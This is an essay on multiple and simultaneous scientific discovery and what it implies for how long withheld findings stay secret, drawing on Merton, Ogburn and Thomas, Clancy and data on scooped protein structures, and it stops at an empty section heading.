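# Simultaneous scientific discovery as a base rate for how long secrets hold

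## Multiple discoveries, secrets and the rate of rediscovery

A multiple discovery is one that two or more people make independently of each other. Scholars have collected examples since at least the early nineteenth century, often in arguments about how much progress owes to individual genius. The examples also matter for secrecy, because a discoverer who keeps a result secret gains little if somebody else would have reached it within a year or two, but may gain a great deal if that would have taken fifty years. Governments that classify weapons research therefore depend on how long rediscovery takes, as do AI companies that restrict access to their newest systems' capabilities.

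Natural selection is the standard example. Charles Darwin sketched the theory in 1842 and expanded it in 1844, but published neither version. In June 1858 he received an essay by Alfred Russel Wallace, a fellow naturalist, setting out the same theory. In *To Charles Lyell*, a letter of 18 June to his friend the geologist, Darwin wrote that he "never saw a more striking coincidence" and that even Wallace's terms were headings of his chapters. A week later he assured Lyell that the 1844 version contained everything in Wallace's essay, that the botanist Joseph Hooker had read it years before, and that he did not believe Wallace had drawn on anything in his letters. Hooker and Lyell then sent papers by both men to the Linnean Society, a London society of naturalists. In their covering letter, *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*, they wrote that the two had conceived the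 theory "independently and unknown to one another".

Wallace worked largely independently of Darwin. He had heard from Darwin in 1857, and in a letter of January 1858, quoted by the editors of Darwin's correspondence, he wondered whether Darwin's coming book on species would spare him from writing more on his own hypothesis. He knew the subject of Darwin's work but not its conclusion. The idea stayed with Darwin and his few confidants for sixteen years, counting from the first written sketch. The Linnean Society counts about twenty years of unpublished work in *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species to form Varieties"* (2018).

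The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), used *multiple* as shorthand for a discovery that two or more people or teams make independently. A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team has made. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that the people capable of making a discovery tend to hear of it once it is public, and then work on something else. So a singleton may be a result that nobody else would ever have reached, or one that other teams would soon have reached had they not read about it. Merton hypothesized, in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post, that even apparent singletons are in principle multiples.

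A *withheld finding* is a result that its discoverer deliberately does not publish. Natural selection was one until 1858, though Darwin did not guard it closely. He planned to publish it eventually in a long book, and he had already explained the theory to Lyell and sent an outline to the American botanist Asa Gray. *Independent rediscovery* happens when someone else reaches a withheld finding without a leak, theft or copying.

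### How secrets end

Only some secrets can be rediscovered. In his manual *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist (1993), a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, separates subjective secrets from objective ones. The date of an invasion is subjective because the planners chose it and can change it, and an adversary has to steal it or be told. The number of neutrons that a uranium-235 nucleus releases when it splits is objective because any competent physicist with the right materials and equipment can measure it. The chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* quotes the physicist L. N. Ridenour, who told a US Senate committee in 1946 that a man who will not reveal a number he is thinking of has a secret in the ordinary sense, while one who will not reveal the critical mass of uranium-235 needed for a bomb only obliges others to find it out without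 his help.

Withheld findings are objective secrets. Quist also puts technical methods in this group, but their rediscoveries are harder to count. A fact of nature has one value, whereas engineers can usually do a job such as purifying a metal in several ways. A rival who finds a different method has not, strictly speaking, rediscovered the original, but he may reduce its value to its holder almost as much as if he had.

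A withheld finding can stop being secret in four ways. It can leak through espionage, theft or a careless remark. Outsiders can infer it from clues. Quist notes, for example, that once an army deploys a new weapon, an adversary can watch it in use and deduce some of what the army had classified. Somebody can rediscover the finding independently. Or the holder can release it on purpose, as a government does when it declassifies a document. The historical record of multiples is evidence only about independent rediscovery.

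Estimates of how long secrets last often don't separate these endings. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on science, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. Its members expected secrets to end through "independent discovery, clandestine disclosure or other means" but did not say in what proportion. They offered no sample of secrets as evidence, and informed people have disagreed with such pessimism. Quist cites a 1948 speech by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. Bush complained that the argument that no secret keeps for long "flies in the face of the facts", and cited the years of well-hidden American work on detecting submarines.

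Leaks and rediscoveries also have different causes. In the appendix *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, Quist assumes that the chance of a deliberate betrayal grows in proportion to the number of people who know the secret, at very roughly one spy for every 100,000 people with a security clearance. By that figure, a secret shared by 5,000 people has a 5 per cent chance of being betrayed. Quist trusts the figure only to within a factor of ten and gives no time period for it, so it should not be read as a yearly rate. Quist considers overheard conversation between colleagues a worse risk, because it seems to grow with the square of the number of people on the project. These proportions are more useful than the constants, since they show that the holder of a secret can make a leak less likely by telling fewer people. The holder has no comparable control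 over outsiders who are working on the same problem.

### Base rates and the survival formula

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome across a class of comparable cases. To judge whether a withheld result will stay unfound for ten years, a forecaster can start with the share of comparable results that others found again within ten years, then adjust for particulars such as how original the idea was and how unusual the method. This estimate does not require knowing who the rivals are. The person judging is often the discoverer, who is badly placed to do it because the rivals who matter most are the ones he has never heard of. Lyell warned Darwin in 1856 that someone might forestall him, and Darwin was still astonished when it happened.

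Calculating a rate of rediscovery requires a denominator. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 multiple discoveries, and others have lengthened it since. Clancy points out that these lists prove multiple discoveries happen but don't show how common they are, because the compilers never surveyed the whole population of ideas from which the cases came.

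The quantity a forecaster wants is the *rediscovery rate*, r: the chance per year that someone independently reaches a finding that nobody has yet found again. If r is constant, then over any short interval dt the share of secrets still unfound, S, shrinks by r × S × dt. Starting from S = 1, that gives

S(t) = exp(−rt)

for the share still unfound after t years. The *half-life* of a secret is the time by which half of a set of comparable secrets have ended. Setting S(t) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / r, or 0.693/r. It describes the set and makes no promise about any member of it, which may come out in the first week or outlast everyone concerned.

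Clancy uses a rate of 2 to 3 per cent a year for an ordinary research idea. At the midpoint, r = 0.025, the half-life is 0.693/0.025, or about 28 years, and about 61 per cent of such findings are still unfound after twenty years. Clancy compounds the rate yearly, so if 97 to 98 per cent of findings remain unfound each year, 54 to 67 per cent remain unfound after twenty. At rates this low, yearly compounding and the exponential formula give nearly the same result. At 10 per cent a year, they leave 12 and 14 per cent respectively after twenty years, a difference that is still small compared with the uncertainty in r.

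A secret lasts t years only if it is neither rediscovered nor leaked in that time. If the two risks are independent, the chances of escaping them multiply. With a rediscovery rate r and a leak rate l, the surviving share is exp(−rt) × exp(−lt) = exp(−(r + l)t), so the rates add. Adding a leak rate of 0.05 a year to the rediscovery rate of 0.025 gives a total of 0.075 and cuts the half-life to about 9 years. Leaks would then end two-thirds of the secrets that are lost. Rates for inference from clues and for deliberate release can be added in the same way.

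| Share of secrets still intact after | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery only (0.025 a year) | 88% | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| Rediscovery and leaks (0.075 a year) | 69% | 47% | 22% | 2% |

Adding the rates also helps interpret estimates like the Defense Science Board's. If the total rate is constant, the average life of a secret is one divided by that rate, so a five-year average corresponds to a rate of 0.2 a year. If rediscovery contributed 0.025 a year, leaks, inference and release would account for seven of every eight endings. Neither figure is reliable enough to support strong conclusions, but the calculation shows that secrets could be short-lived on average even if independent rediscovery were slow.

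A constant rate is a simplification. Clancy suggests that the rate for a given idea might rise as researchers fill in the knowledge around it, or fall as the field moves on to other questions. Rates also differ between ideas. Suppose that half of a batch of findings have a rediscovery rate of 0.10 a year and the other half a rate of 0.01. After twenty years, about 48 per cent of the batch has not been rediscovered, compared with 33 per cent if every finding had the average rate of 0.055. The easily found results tend to be rediscovered early, so 86 per cent of the remaining findings belong to the slow half. A single half-life therefore fits few of the findings in a mixed set, and secrets that have already lasted a long time are a poor guide to how long a new one will last.

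### The claim that rediscovery caps the delay

The rate of leaks cannot be negative, so adding it to r can only shorten a secret's life. The claim under examination is therefore that the time to independent rediscovery is the longest delay secrecy can provide. Quist comes close to stating this for weapons. He uses "lead time" for the period during which classification keeps information from an adversary, and his baseline is the time the information would normally have taken to travel without classification. He concludes that if the security system works as planned, the lead time lasts until the adversary discovers the information independently or the government releases it.

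In the formula, perfect security sets l to zero but does not change r, because the claim assumes that secrecy has no effect on r. The government in the worked example could lengthen the half-life of its secrets from 9 years to 28 by stopping every leak, provided that it also released nothing and gave outsiders no clues. After that, more spending on guards and clearances would not lengthen it further.

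The size of the cap depends on r, and there are three views about r. The first is that someone else would soon make most discoveries if the original discoverer had not. Merton's hypothesis was that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. The second, which Clancy holds about the ordinary paper or patent, is that most findings would not be rediscovered for decades if the first discoverer had kept them secret. The third is that there is no single rate, because the time to rediscovery depends on how many capable people are searching.

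## The view that most discoveries would soon be made by someone else

The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber gave this view an early general theory in *The Superorganic* (1917), where he wanted to separate the growth of civilization from biological heredity. He argued that knowledge reaches people through tradition, which is as separate from the people who carry it as news is from the messenger. Alex Golub, who edited the essay in 2013, writes in his introduction that this means anyone of above-average intelligence may be able to produce an innovation once their culture is ready for it, but even the greatest invention fails to take root before then. For example, Darwin and Wallace both reached the theory of natural selection, and neither would have won acceptance for it in an unprepared society.

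Edward Sapir, a linguist and fellow anthropologist, replied the same year in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* He asked whether Napoleon had made no difference to the development of Europe, and remarked that Kroeber had shrewdly drawn his examples from inventions and scientific theories. That is a fair complaint about a theory of all history, but it matters less for secrecy, because inventions and scientific results are what governments and companies withhold.

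Five years later, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) supplied the evidence, a list of 148 multiples. According to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. A typical entry gives a discovery, its claimants and their dates. For instance, three astronomers measured the parallax of a star in 1838, and three men connected sunspots with disturbances on the earth in 1852. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever the inventor is.

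Ogburn's explanation was that inventions accumulate. A society with metals, steam and electricity has more to combine than one with stone tools and skins, so it invents more, and a fundamental invention such as steam power leads to a series of others. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kelly argues that if history ran again, the same inventions would appear in roughly the same order. He cites three kinds of evidence: independent invention, technical trends that hold steady despite efforts to shift them, and ancient continents that developed technologies in a similar sequence with little or no contact. But a predictable order doesn't establish how soon someone else would make a given invention. An invention could be certain to arrive within a century and still give its first holder thirty years alone with it.

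### Singletons as multiples cut short

Merton extended the argument to singletons, discoveries with only one known discoverer. The historian John Hedley Brooke sums up Merton's hypothesis by calling singletons "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that others would have made the same discoveries if publication had not stopped them. If Merton was right, the many singletons in the record are not evidence that a secret will last, because other researchers can keep working toward a finding that has not been published.

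Working scientists have sometimes agreed. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes the graph theorist Frank Harary, who thought that independent discovery was probably the rule in his subject, though he gave the subject's rapid growth as a reason. Merton also liked to point out that the hypothesis was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Engels, Einstein and many others had stated versions of it. This illustrates the hypothesis but is poor evidence for it, because the later authors could have read the earlier ones.

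Merton's main evidence for forestalling is how scientists behave. People who expected to be alone on a problem would have little reason to hurry. Merton describes researchers who keep quiet early in an inquiry, rush out papers to establish a claim, and fight over priority afterwards. In one survey, eminent American scientists named rivalry as a motive for their work more often than anything except curiosity. In 1828, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon complained that scientists worked hastily and in seclusion because they feared competitors. A 1958 editorial in *Science* described a new American information exchange as a way to spare scientists the distress of finding, with a manuscript ready to post, that someone else had done the work. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, found the same concerns in James Watson's memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure,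 which describes a race between laboratories in Cambridge and California. Other scientists consider giving up when they learn that a rival is ahead, as Wallace did when he learned of Darwin's planned book.

Merton's most detailed case is Sigmund Freud. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed an interest in priority, although his biographer Ernest Jones wrote that he was never interested in it. Freud persuaded his collaborator Josef Breuer to publish early because the French psychologist Pierre Janet had anticipated some of Breuer's results. Freud looked back fondly on his years of isolation, when no rival hurried him and he could delay publishing what he knew for as long as he liked. He had also lost a discovery to a friend, Carl Koller. In 1884 Freud was planning to experiment with cocaine, and guessed that any number of other people might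 be doing the same. He broke off the work to visit his fiancée, and Koller carried out the decisive experiments on cocaine as a local anaesthetic.

Freud hurried only when he had rivals, which suggests that he was responding to actual competition, but scientists' fear of being beaten to a discovery is weak evidence of how often it happens. A scientist who stands to lose several years' work may reasonably hurry even if the risk is only 5 per cent. An abandoned project also doesn't prove that the scientist would have finished it. Merton conceded that historians usually don't know how many people tried a problem and failed. Later surveys that asked scientists how often a rival had beaten them are a better guide than their fears.

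Merton applied the theory to genius as well. He held that others would also make a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of lesser scientists rather than a single replacement. As evidence, he cited the many cases in which a great scientist and someone else had independently made the same discovery. On this account, if an exceptional researcher kept a whole body of work secret, others would find it piece by piece, and the last piece might stay hidden long after the first was found.

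### The 264 cases and the gaps between discoverers

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, drew on 264 multiple discoveries that he had studied with Barber. Later writers usually report that 179 of these had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five, 8 had six, 1 had seven and 2 had nine. They also report that the discoveries fell within one year of each other in about a fifth of the cases and were ten years or more apart in about a third.

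The dates in Ogburn and Thomas's list give somewhat shorter gaps. 120 of the entries numbered 9 to 148 have usable dates for at least two claimants. The first two dates fall in the same year in 43 of these entries (36 per cent) and are ten or more years apart in 31 (26 per cent). The median gap is three years.

If every discovery is a potential multiple, as Merton thought, and withheld findings would follow the timetable of his 264 cases, a government that classified a discovery would have an even chance of keeping it to itself for about three to six years. If others find a fifth of withheld findings within one year, the survival formula gives r = 0.22 and a half-life of about 3 years. If a third remain undiscovered by others after ten years, it gives r = 0.11 and a half-life of about 6 years. The estimates differ because the cases do not share a single rate.

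The true figure is probably longer. The list gives 1858 for both Darwin and Wallace, a gap of zero, although Darwin had written down his theory sixteen years earlier. Publication also prevents slow rediscoveries more often than quick ones, so most gaps on the lists are short.

Many of the long gaps involve results that other scientists had overlooked. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in the 1860s, but they received little attention until three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Ogburn and Thomas remarked that most of their widely separated dates had special explanations, and gave Mendel as an example. Merton compared an overlooked result to a signal lost in noise, which somebody has to send again. These cases are more instructive about secrecy because an unread paper, like a withheld finding, leaves the discovery open for someone else to make.

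### The objection from chance

Some discoveries would have several discoverers even if none were inevitable. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. By chance, about 37 per cent of the apples get no hand, 37 per cent get one, and 26 per cent get two or more. Although more than a third of the apples would still be on the tree, a historian who saw only the picked ones would find that 42 per cent of them had several claimants, and might conclude that somebody was bound to pick them.

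Price's example follows the Poisson distribution, which applies when many people search and each has a small, independent chance of making a given discovery. If μ is the average number of people who succeed, the chance that exactly k of them do is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

For the apples, μ is 1. For real discoveries, a historian has to estimate μ from the lists, which leave out the discoveries that nobody made (k = 0) and the singletons (k = 1). The estimate therefore depends on the relative numbers of doublets, triplets and larger multiples.

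A quick way to estimate μ uses only the two largest groups, doublets and triplets. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3. In Merton and Barber's collection, it is 51/179, or 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. A maximum-likelihood fit, which finds the μ that makes the full set of counts most probable, gives about 1.40 because a handful of very large multiples raise the average.

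The table compares both fits with the actual counts. The last column uses the logarithmic series, a distribution that arises when the chance of success varies enormously from one discovery to another. Under this distribution, the number of cases with k discoverers is proportional to q^k/k, and the best fit is q of about 0.50.

| Number of discoverers | Listed | Poisson, μ = 0.85 | Poisson, μ = 1.40 | Logarithmic series |
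|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 194 | 156 | 171 |
| 3 | 51 | 55 | 73 | 57 |
| 4 | 17 | 12 | 26 | 21 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 7 or more | 3 | under 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Multiples as a share of all discoveries made | not known | 37% | 54% | 28% |

Neither Poisson fit predicts enough large multiples. Even the fit with μ at 1.40 predicts only about 2 cases with six discoverers, while the collection has 8. The logarithmic series fits the large multiples better, which suggests that some discoveries were open to far more people than others. But the three fits give very different estimates for singletons, which the data don't cover, so the same 264 cases are compatible with multiples making up anywhere from about a quarter to more than half of all discoveries.

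The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the Poisson model in 1978 on the collections of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. According to *Abstracts 1-199*, his summaries of his own papers, the model predicts almost all the variation in the sizes of multiples. However, doublets and triplets make up 87 per cent of Merton and Barber's cases, so a model can predict most of the variation and still be wrong about the large multiples. Simonton argued that progress is far from inevitable, because discoveries are not probable enough to avoid a large proportion of total failures. In the two Poisson fits above, 43 and 25 per cent of possible discoveries are never made. He also rejected the theory of the indispensable genius, because luck plays too large a part. In 1979 he compared chance, genius and the spirit of the age as explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance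 explained the multiples best, followed by the spirit of the age.

Simonton's argument refutes the view that discoveries are inevitable, but it doesn't make secrets much safer. In the Poisson model, one person's success has no effect on anyone else's, so if somebody makes a discovery and hides it, the chance that at least one other person also makes it is 1 − e^(−μ). This is 57 per cent when μ is 0.85 and 75 per cent when μ is 1.40. The logarithmic series gives 50 per cent. These figures are higher than the shares in the table because each multiple has several discoverers, so a discoverer picked at random is more likely to be involved in a multiple than a discovery picked at random is to be one.

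None of these calculations includes time, and the holder of a secret needs to know how soon someone else will find it. In *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (2011), a blog post about mathematics and computing, the computer scientist Ken Regan treats proofs of a theorem as events that arrive at a constant rate. The time that the first proof took is then a rough estimate of how much longer the second would take. Five celebrated theorems, each with two independent proofs, had waited between 6 and 53 years from clear formulation to solution. Regan's rounded average of 25 years corresponds to a rate of 4 per cent a year. If news of a proof takes about a year to spread, roughly 4 per cent of prominent theorems should have a second independent prover. For a proof that its discoverer kept secret, the same rate means a half-life of about 17 years, several times longer than the gaps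 between listed multiples suggest.

Regan's co-author thought coincidences were more common than that in the fields he knew best. In a comment on the post, the mathematician Tim Gowers objected to the constant rate, because new results supply tools that can make a seemingly hopeless problem reasonable to work on. Another commenter described how journal editors received, within a few days in the autumn of 1984, four announcements of the same new invariant, a formula that helps mathematicians tell knots apart. The four groups had worked independently, but all drew on recent work by Vaughan Jones. The commenter said mathematicians could easily have found the formula in the 1960s.

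Whitty calls such a prior result an "unlocking idea". He gives the example of Yitang Zhang and James Maynard, who made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013 after a breakthrough by others in 2005. He also says that some proofs need such heavy machinery that only a small, well-coordinated group can attempt them. He thinks simultaneous discovery was very unlikely for one such proof, about colouring graphs, which was completed in 1998. So someone who makes a discovery with decades-old methods probably has more time before others make it too than someone who makes it a few months after the decisive method appeared.

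### Which cases belong on the lists

Compilers who work from biographies and histories collect famous discoveries, which may be unusual. Defenders of inevitability can answer that obscure multiples go unrecorded, and Simonton agrees that the true number may be much higher, particularly for cases with few discoverers. In the Poisson model, though, missing doublets imply a lower share of multiples, because a distribution with more doublets relative to larger cases must also have more singletons relative to doublets. If compilers had missed half the doublets and none of the larger cases, μ would be only 0.43 and multiples would make up 20 per cent of discoveries.

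Famous discoveries may be the right ones to count, because a government is more likely to withhold something like a jet engine than the contents of an average journal article. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s, as the writer Brian Potter notes in a piece quoted by (Roughly) Daily. But nobody has compiled a list of famous discoveries made only once to compare with the simultaneous ones.

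Critics have also questioned whether the people on the lists discovered the same thing. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in 1966 that many supposed duplicate inventions are only of the same general type. Ogburn and Thomas's entry for the telegraph, for example, covers Joseph Henry in 1831 and three sets of inventors in 1837, whose devices worked in different ways. In 1978 the historian of technology Edward Constant pointed out similar differences among steam turbines and water wheels. The anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser had given a general reason to expect such differences in his reply to Kroeber. According to Savage Minds' *Responses to the Superorganic* (2013), he thought innovators inevitably put something of their own individuality into what they add to a culture.

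Scientific theories raise the same problem. Ogburn and Thomas credit the conservation of energy to five men between 1843 and 1847. The historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, argued that the experiments and concepts behind the theory emerged rapidly and often in a disorderly way, and that scientists assembled them into the theory soon afterwards. He therefore denied that it was one simultaneous discovery. If Kuhn was right, hiding one of those pieces would have delayed other scientists less than Ogburn and Thomas's list implies, but no single rival would have reproduced the whole theory.

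The strength of this objection varies by field. Mathematicians can check whether two results are the same, and some of their multiples match too specifically to be explained by a loose description. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers, and their work appeared posthumously in 1712 and 1713. Whitty cites historians who examined the possible contacts between the two cultures and judged the discoveries independent. Machines listed as the same invention often share only a purpose. That weakens the lists more as evidence about how discovery works than as evidence about secrecy, since a rival with a different method can also take away a secret holder's advantage.

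The lists also contain shared mistakes. Ogburn and Thomas credit both Goethe and the naturalist Lorenz Oken with the theory that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, which anatomists later abandoned. Because the theory was false, the two men cannot have reached it by discovering the same fact of nature, so the coincidence suggests that they drew on ideas already in circulation. This supports Kroeber's emphasis on culture better than the idea that isolated searchers happen to find the same thing.

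In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner challenged the chance model's assumption that discoveries are independent. They fitted a distribution in which each discovery makes another less likely, because news of it reaches the remaining searchers, and they took the result as support for the spirit of the age over luck. Their assumption is a mathematical version of Merton's forestalling. Simonton replied in 1986 that their model still rested on chance. He also ran six simulations, starting with simple chance and adding complications such as communication between searchers and differences in difficulty. All six produced the same distribution of sizes but gave different numbers of possible discoveries that nobody makes. The sizes of known multiples therefore cannot show how many other discoverers publication holds back, who would keep working if the discovery were secret.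 Estimating their number requires evidence about scientists who were still working on a problem when someone else published the answer.

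## The view that most findings would not be found again for decades

Clancy finds it quite plausible that if an average paper or patent had never existed, nobody else would have produced the same work within twenty years. He relies on counts of whole populations of research projects, including those that had no rival, which lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out.

The oldest count comes from a survey that the sociologist W. O. Hagstrom ran in the spring of 1966. He questioned a random sample of mathematicians, statisticians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities, and 1,947 of them replied. In *Competition in Science* (1974), he reported that more than 60 per cent said another scientist had published a discovery before them at least once in their careers, which scientists now call getting scooped.

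A career contains many projects, so that figure supports Merton less than it seems to. Clancy therefore prefers a question about current work, reprinted in *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008): "How concerned are you that you might be anticipated in your current research?" Clancy reports that 1.2 per cent chose "I have already been anticipated", one of the five possible answers. If the average respondent was halfway through a project and the risk was steady, the chance of getting scooped over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

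The two answers are consistent only if the scientists had worked on many projects. Clancy's exact figure for the career question is that 63 per cent of scientists had lost at least one project to a rival. At 2.5 per cent a project, that would take about 39 projects each. If they had averaged 20 projects, the chance per project would have to be nearly 5 per cent. The 1.2 per cent may also be too low, because a scientist who gave up a project after seeing a rival's paper might no longer have counted it as current research.

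Competition may have grown since 1966. Hong and Walsh compared the results of Hagstrom's survey with those of a similar one in 1998. Among experimental biologists, the share who were at least slightly concerned about being anticipated rose from 63 to 81 per cent, though it hardly changed among physicists. Across biology, mathematics and physics, the share who did not feel safe discussing their current work with everyone in their field rose from 49 to 72 per cent. Scientists who share less with each other are more likely to duplicate each other's work unknowingly.

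### Protein structures, paper pairs and patents

Surveys depend on what scientists notice and remember. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) instead used records from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Journals require biologists to deposit a structure there before publishing it. The archive keeps the deposit confidential until its release, usually 2 to 6 months later, and releases it within a year even if the team never publishes. Hill and Stein counted a team as scooped if a rival's structure of the same or a closely related protein was released after the team had deposited its own but before the team's was released. The scooped team had therefore finished its work without seeing the rival's structure.

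In one of these races, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, were working out how the enzyme cytochrome P450cam binds to a partner protein. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure a week before Leiden. The archive released Irvine's structure on 19 June 2013 and Leiden's on 21 August. The Leiden team wrote in its paper that the two structures were essentially identical. If Irvine had withheld its result, the structure would still have become public about two months later through Leiden's release.

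Such races were uncommon. Between 1999 and 2017 they involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5 per cent, and Hill and Stein put the chance of getting scooped at 2.9 per cent. They also asked structural biologists to imagine having just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance that a rival would scoop it before publication. The average estimate was 27 per cent, while the actual figure for comparable high-profile projects was 8.1 per cent. Merton had used scientists' fear of rivals as evidence that rivals were common, but scientists in this field, at least, greatly overestimated the risk.

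Clancy adds three counts from other researchers. Painter and colleagues searched evolutionary medicine papers from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms that were new to the field and appeared again in a later year. Of 3,488 such terms, 197 (5.6 per cent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Most of these terms already existed in another field, so a duplicate usually means that two or more papers imported the same idea. Clancy thinks the true rate is closer to 2 or 3 per cent because some authors used a new term in several of their own papers, but he has no count of those authors.

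Bikard looked for pairs of biomedical papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parenthesis. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. His method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three papers that cite them together. If only one paper in a hundred was eligible, the rate would be 3.7 pairs per hundred eligible papers. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses any duplicate whose authors abandoned it, or whose rival received most of the citations.

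The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy assumes every one was a case of simultaneous invention and compares them with 6.3 million successful applications, which gives 0.02 per cent. But an interference requires two applicants, so these records leave out any inventor who learned of a rival's work and decided not to apply.

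Clancy's other patent estimate is much higher. In a sample of patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners cited about 14 per cent when rejecting a later application, filed between 2008 and 2017, for lack of novelty. Many applicants overcome such a rejection by narrowing their claims. In a second sample, examiners rejected 56 per cent of applications for lack of novelty at some point, and 32 per cent of applications never became patents. If all of those failures were due to lack of novelty, 57 per cent of the applications rejected for that reason (32 divided by 56) never became patents. Applying that share to the 14 per cent gives 8 per cent of patents reinvented within about ten years, or 0.8 per cent a year.

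Clancy is reluctant to rely much on this. The 8 per cent leaves out inventors who gave up after searching the records, and it includes people who copied a patent and failed to disguise it. Still, it is nearly 400 times the figure from interferences in the same patent system, so these estimates depend heavily on what researchers count as a duplicate and how long they wait for one.

| Population | What counted as a duplicate | Time allowed | Share |
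|---|---|---|---|
| American academic scientists, 1966 | A rival had already published the respondent's current project | The project so far | 1.2% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | A rival's structure came out between deposit and release | Usually 2 to 6 months | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two or more papers introduced the term | One calendar year | 5.6% |
| Biomedical papers | A pair that later papers cite together | No fixed limit | 0.04% |
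| American patents, applications from 1996 to 2012 | An interference decision | No fixed limit | 0.02% |
| American patents, issued 1999–2007 | A later application failed for lack of novelty | About 10 years | At most 8% |

### From scooped projects to a twenty-year estimate

None of these counts directly measures how long a finding would wait if its discoverer kept it secret, but Clancy estimates this from the risk of being scooped. He imagines a researcher who needs a year to publish an idea, has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being scooped during that year, and then drops the idea. He assumes that everyone else carries on as before, so the chance that somebody publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent in each following year. Compounding that risk over twenty years gives his figure of 54 to 67 per cent of findings still unfound.

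Clancy thinks this overstates how often others would find the idea, because research often takes longer than a year. If the 2 to 3 per cent chance covers two years, 74 to 82 per cent of ideas would still be unfound after twenty years. At 0.1 per cent a year, which is closer to the figures for paper pairs and interferences, 98 per cent would still be unfound.

The length of the project is the right period for Hagstrom's survey, but not for the protein structures. Hill and Stein counted only rivals who finished between a team's deposit of a structure and the structure's release, so their 2.9 per cent is the risk over a few months. The table shows how much the period matters if the risk is constant.

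| Period covered by the 2.9 per cent | Rate per year | Half-life | Still unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18% | 4 years | 3% |
| 4 months | 9% | 8 years | 17% |
| 6 months | 6% | 12 years | 31% |
| 1 year (Clancy's assumption) | 3% | 24 years | 56% |
| 2 years | 1.5% | 47 years | 75% |

If a four-month gap is typical, the best census gives a half-life of about 8 years, a third as long as Clancy's assumption implies. Even this may be too long, since Hill and Stein left out races in which the rival teams finished less than two weeks apart.

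Data from earlier in the projects suggest a lower rate. Hill and Stein also identified teams that had collected their experimental data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Where they had the necessary dates, they found 1,778 of these early scoops and 979 late ones. If the same proportion holds for the whole archive, the chance of getting scooped between data collection and release is about 8 per cent. That period lasts roughly two years, so the rate is about 4 per cent a year. It may look lower than the 9 per cent partly because some teams gave up when they saw the rival's structure and so left no record in the archive.

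Neither rate can safely be extended to twenty years, because some findings face more competition than others. Suppose that one protein in ten has a rival team working on it, which will finish in about a year on average, and that the other nine never will. In any four months, about 29 per cent of the rivals will finish, scooping 2.9 per cent of all projects, as in the archive. But after twenty years, 90 per cent of the structures would still not have been found by a second team, compared with 17 per cent if every protein had the same rate of 9 per cent a year. A count covering only a few months cannot distinguish between these cases. If only a few proteins have rivals, a secret that survives for three or four years is probably safe for a long time, unless new teams take up the problem, whereas with a uniform rate it is as much at risk in its tenth year as in its first.

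The rediscovery rate for a single finding can also change over time. Nobody rediscovered Mendel's laws for more than thirty years, and then three people did in 1900. If the rate had been 3 per cent a year throughout, three rediscoveries in one year would have been extremely unlikely. The laws had presumably become easier to find, or more interesting to look for. An estimate based on the first three decades would have been far too low.

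### Scientists cut off from each other

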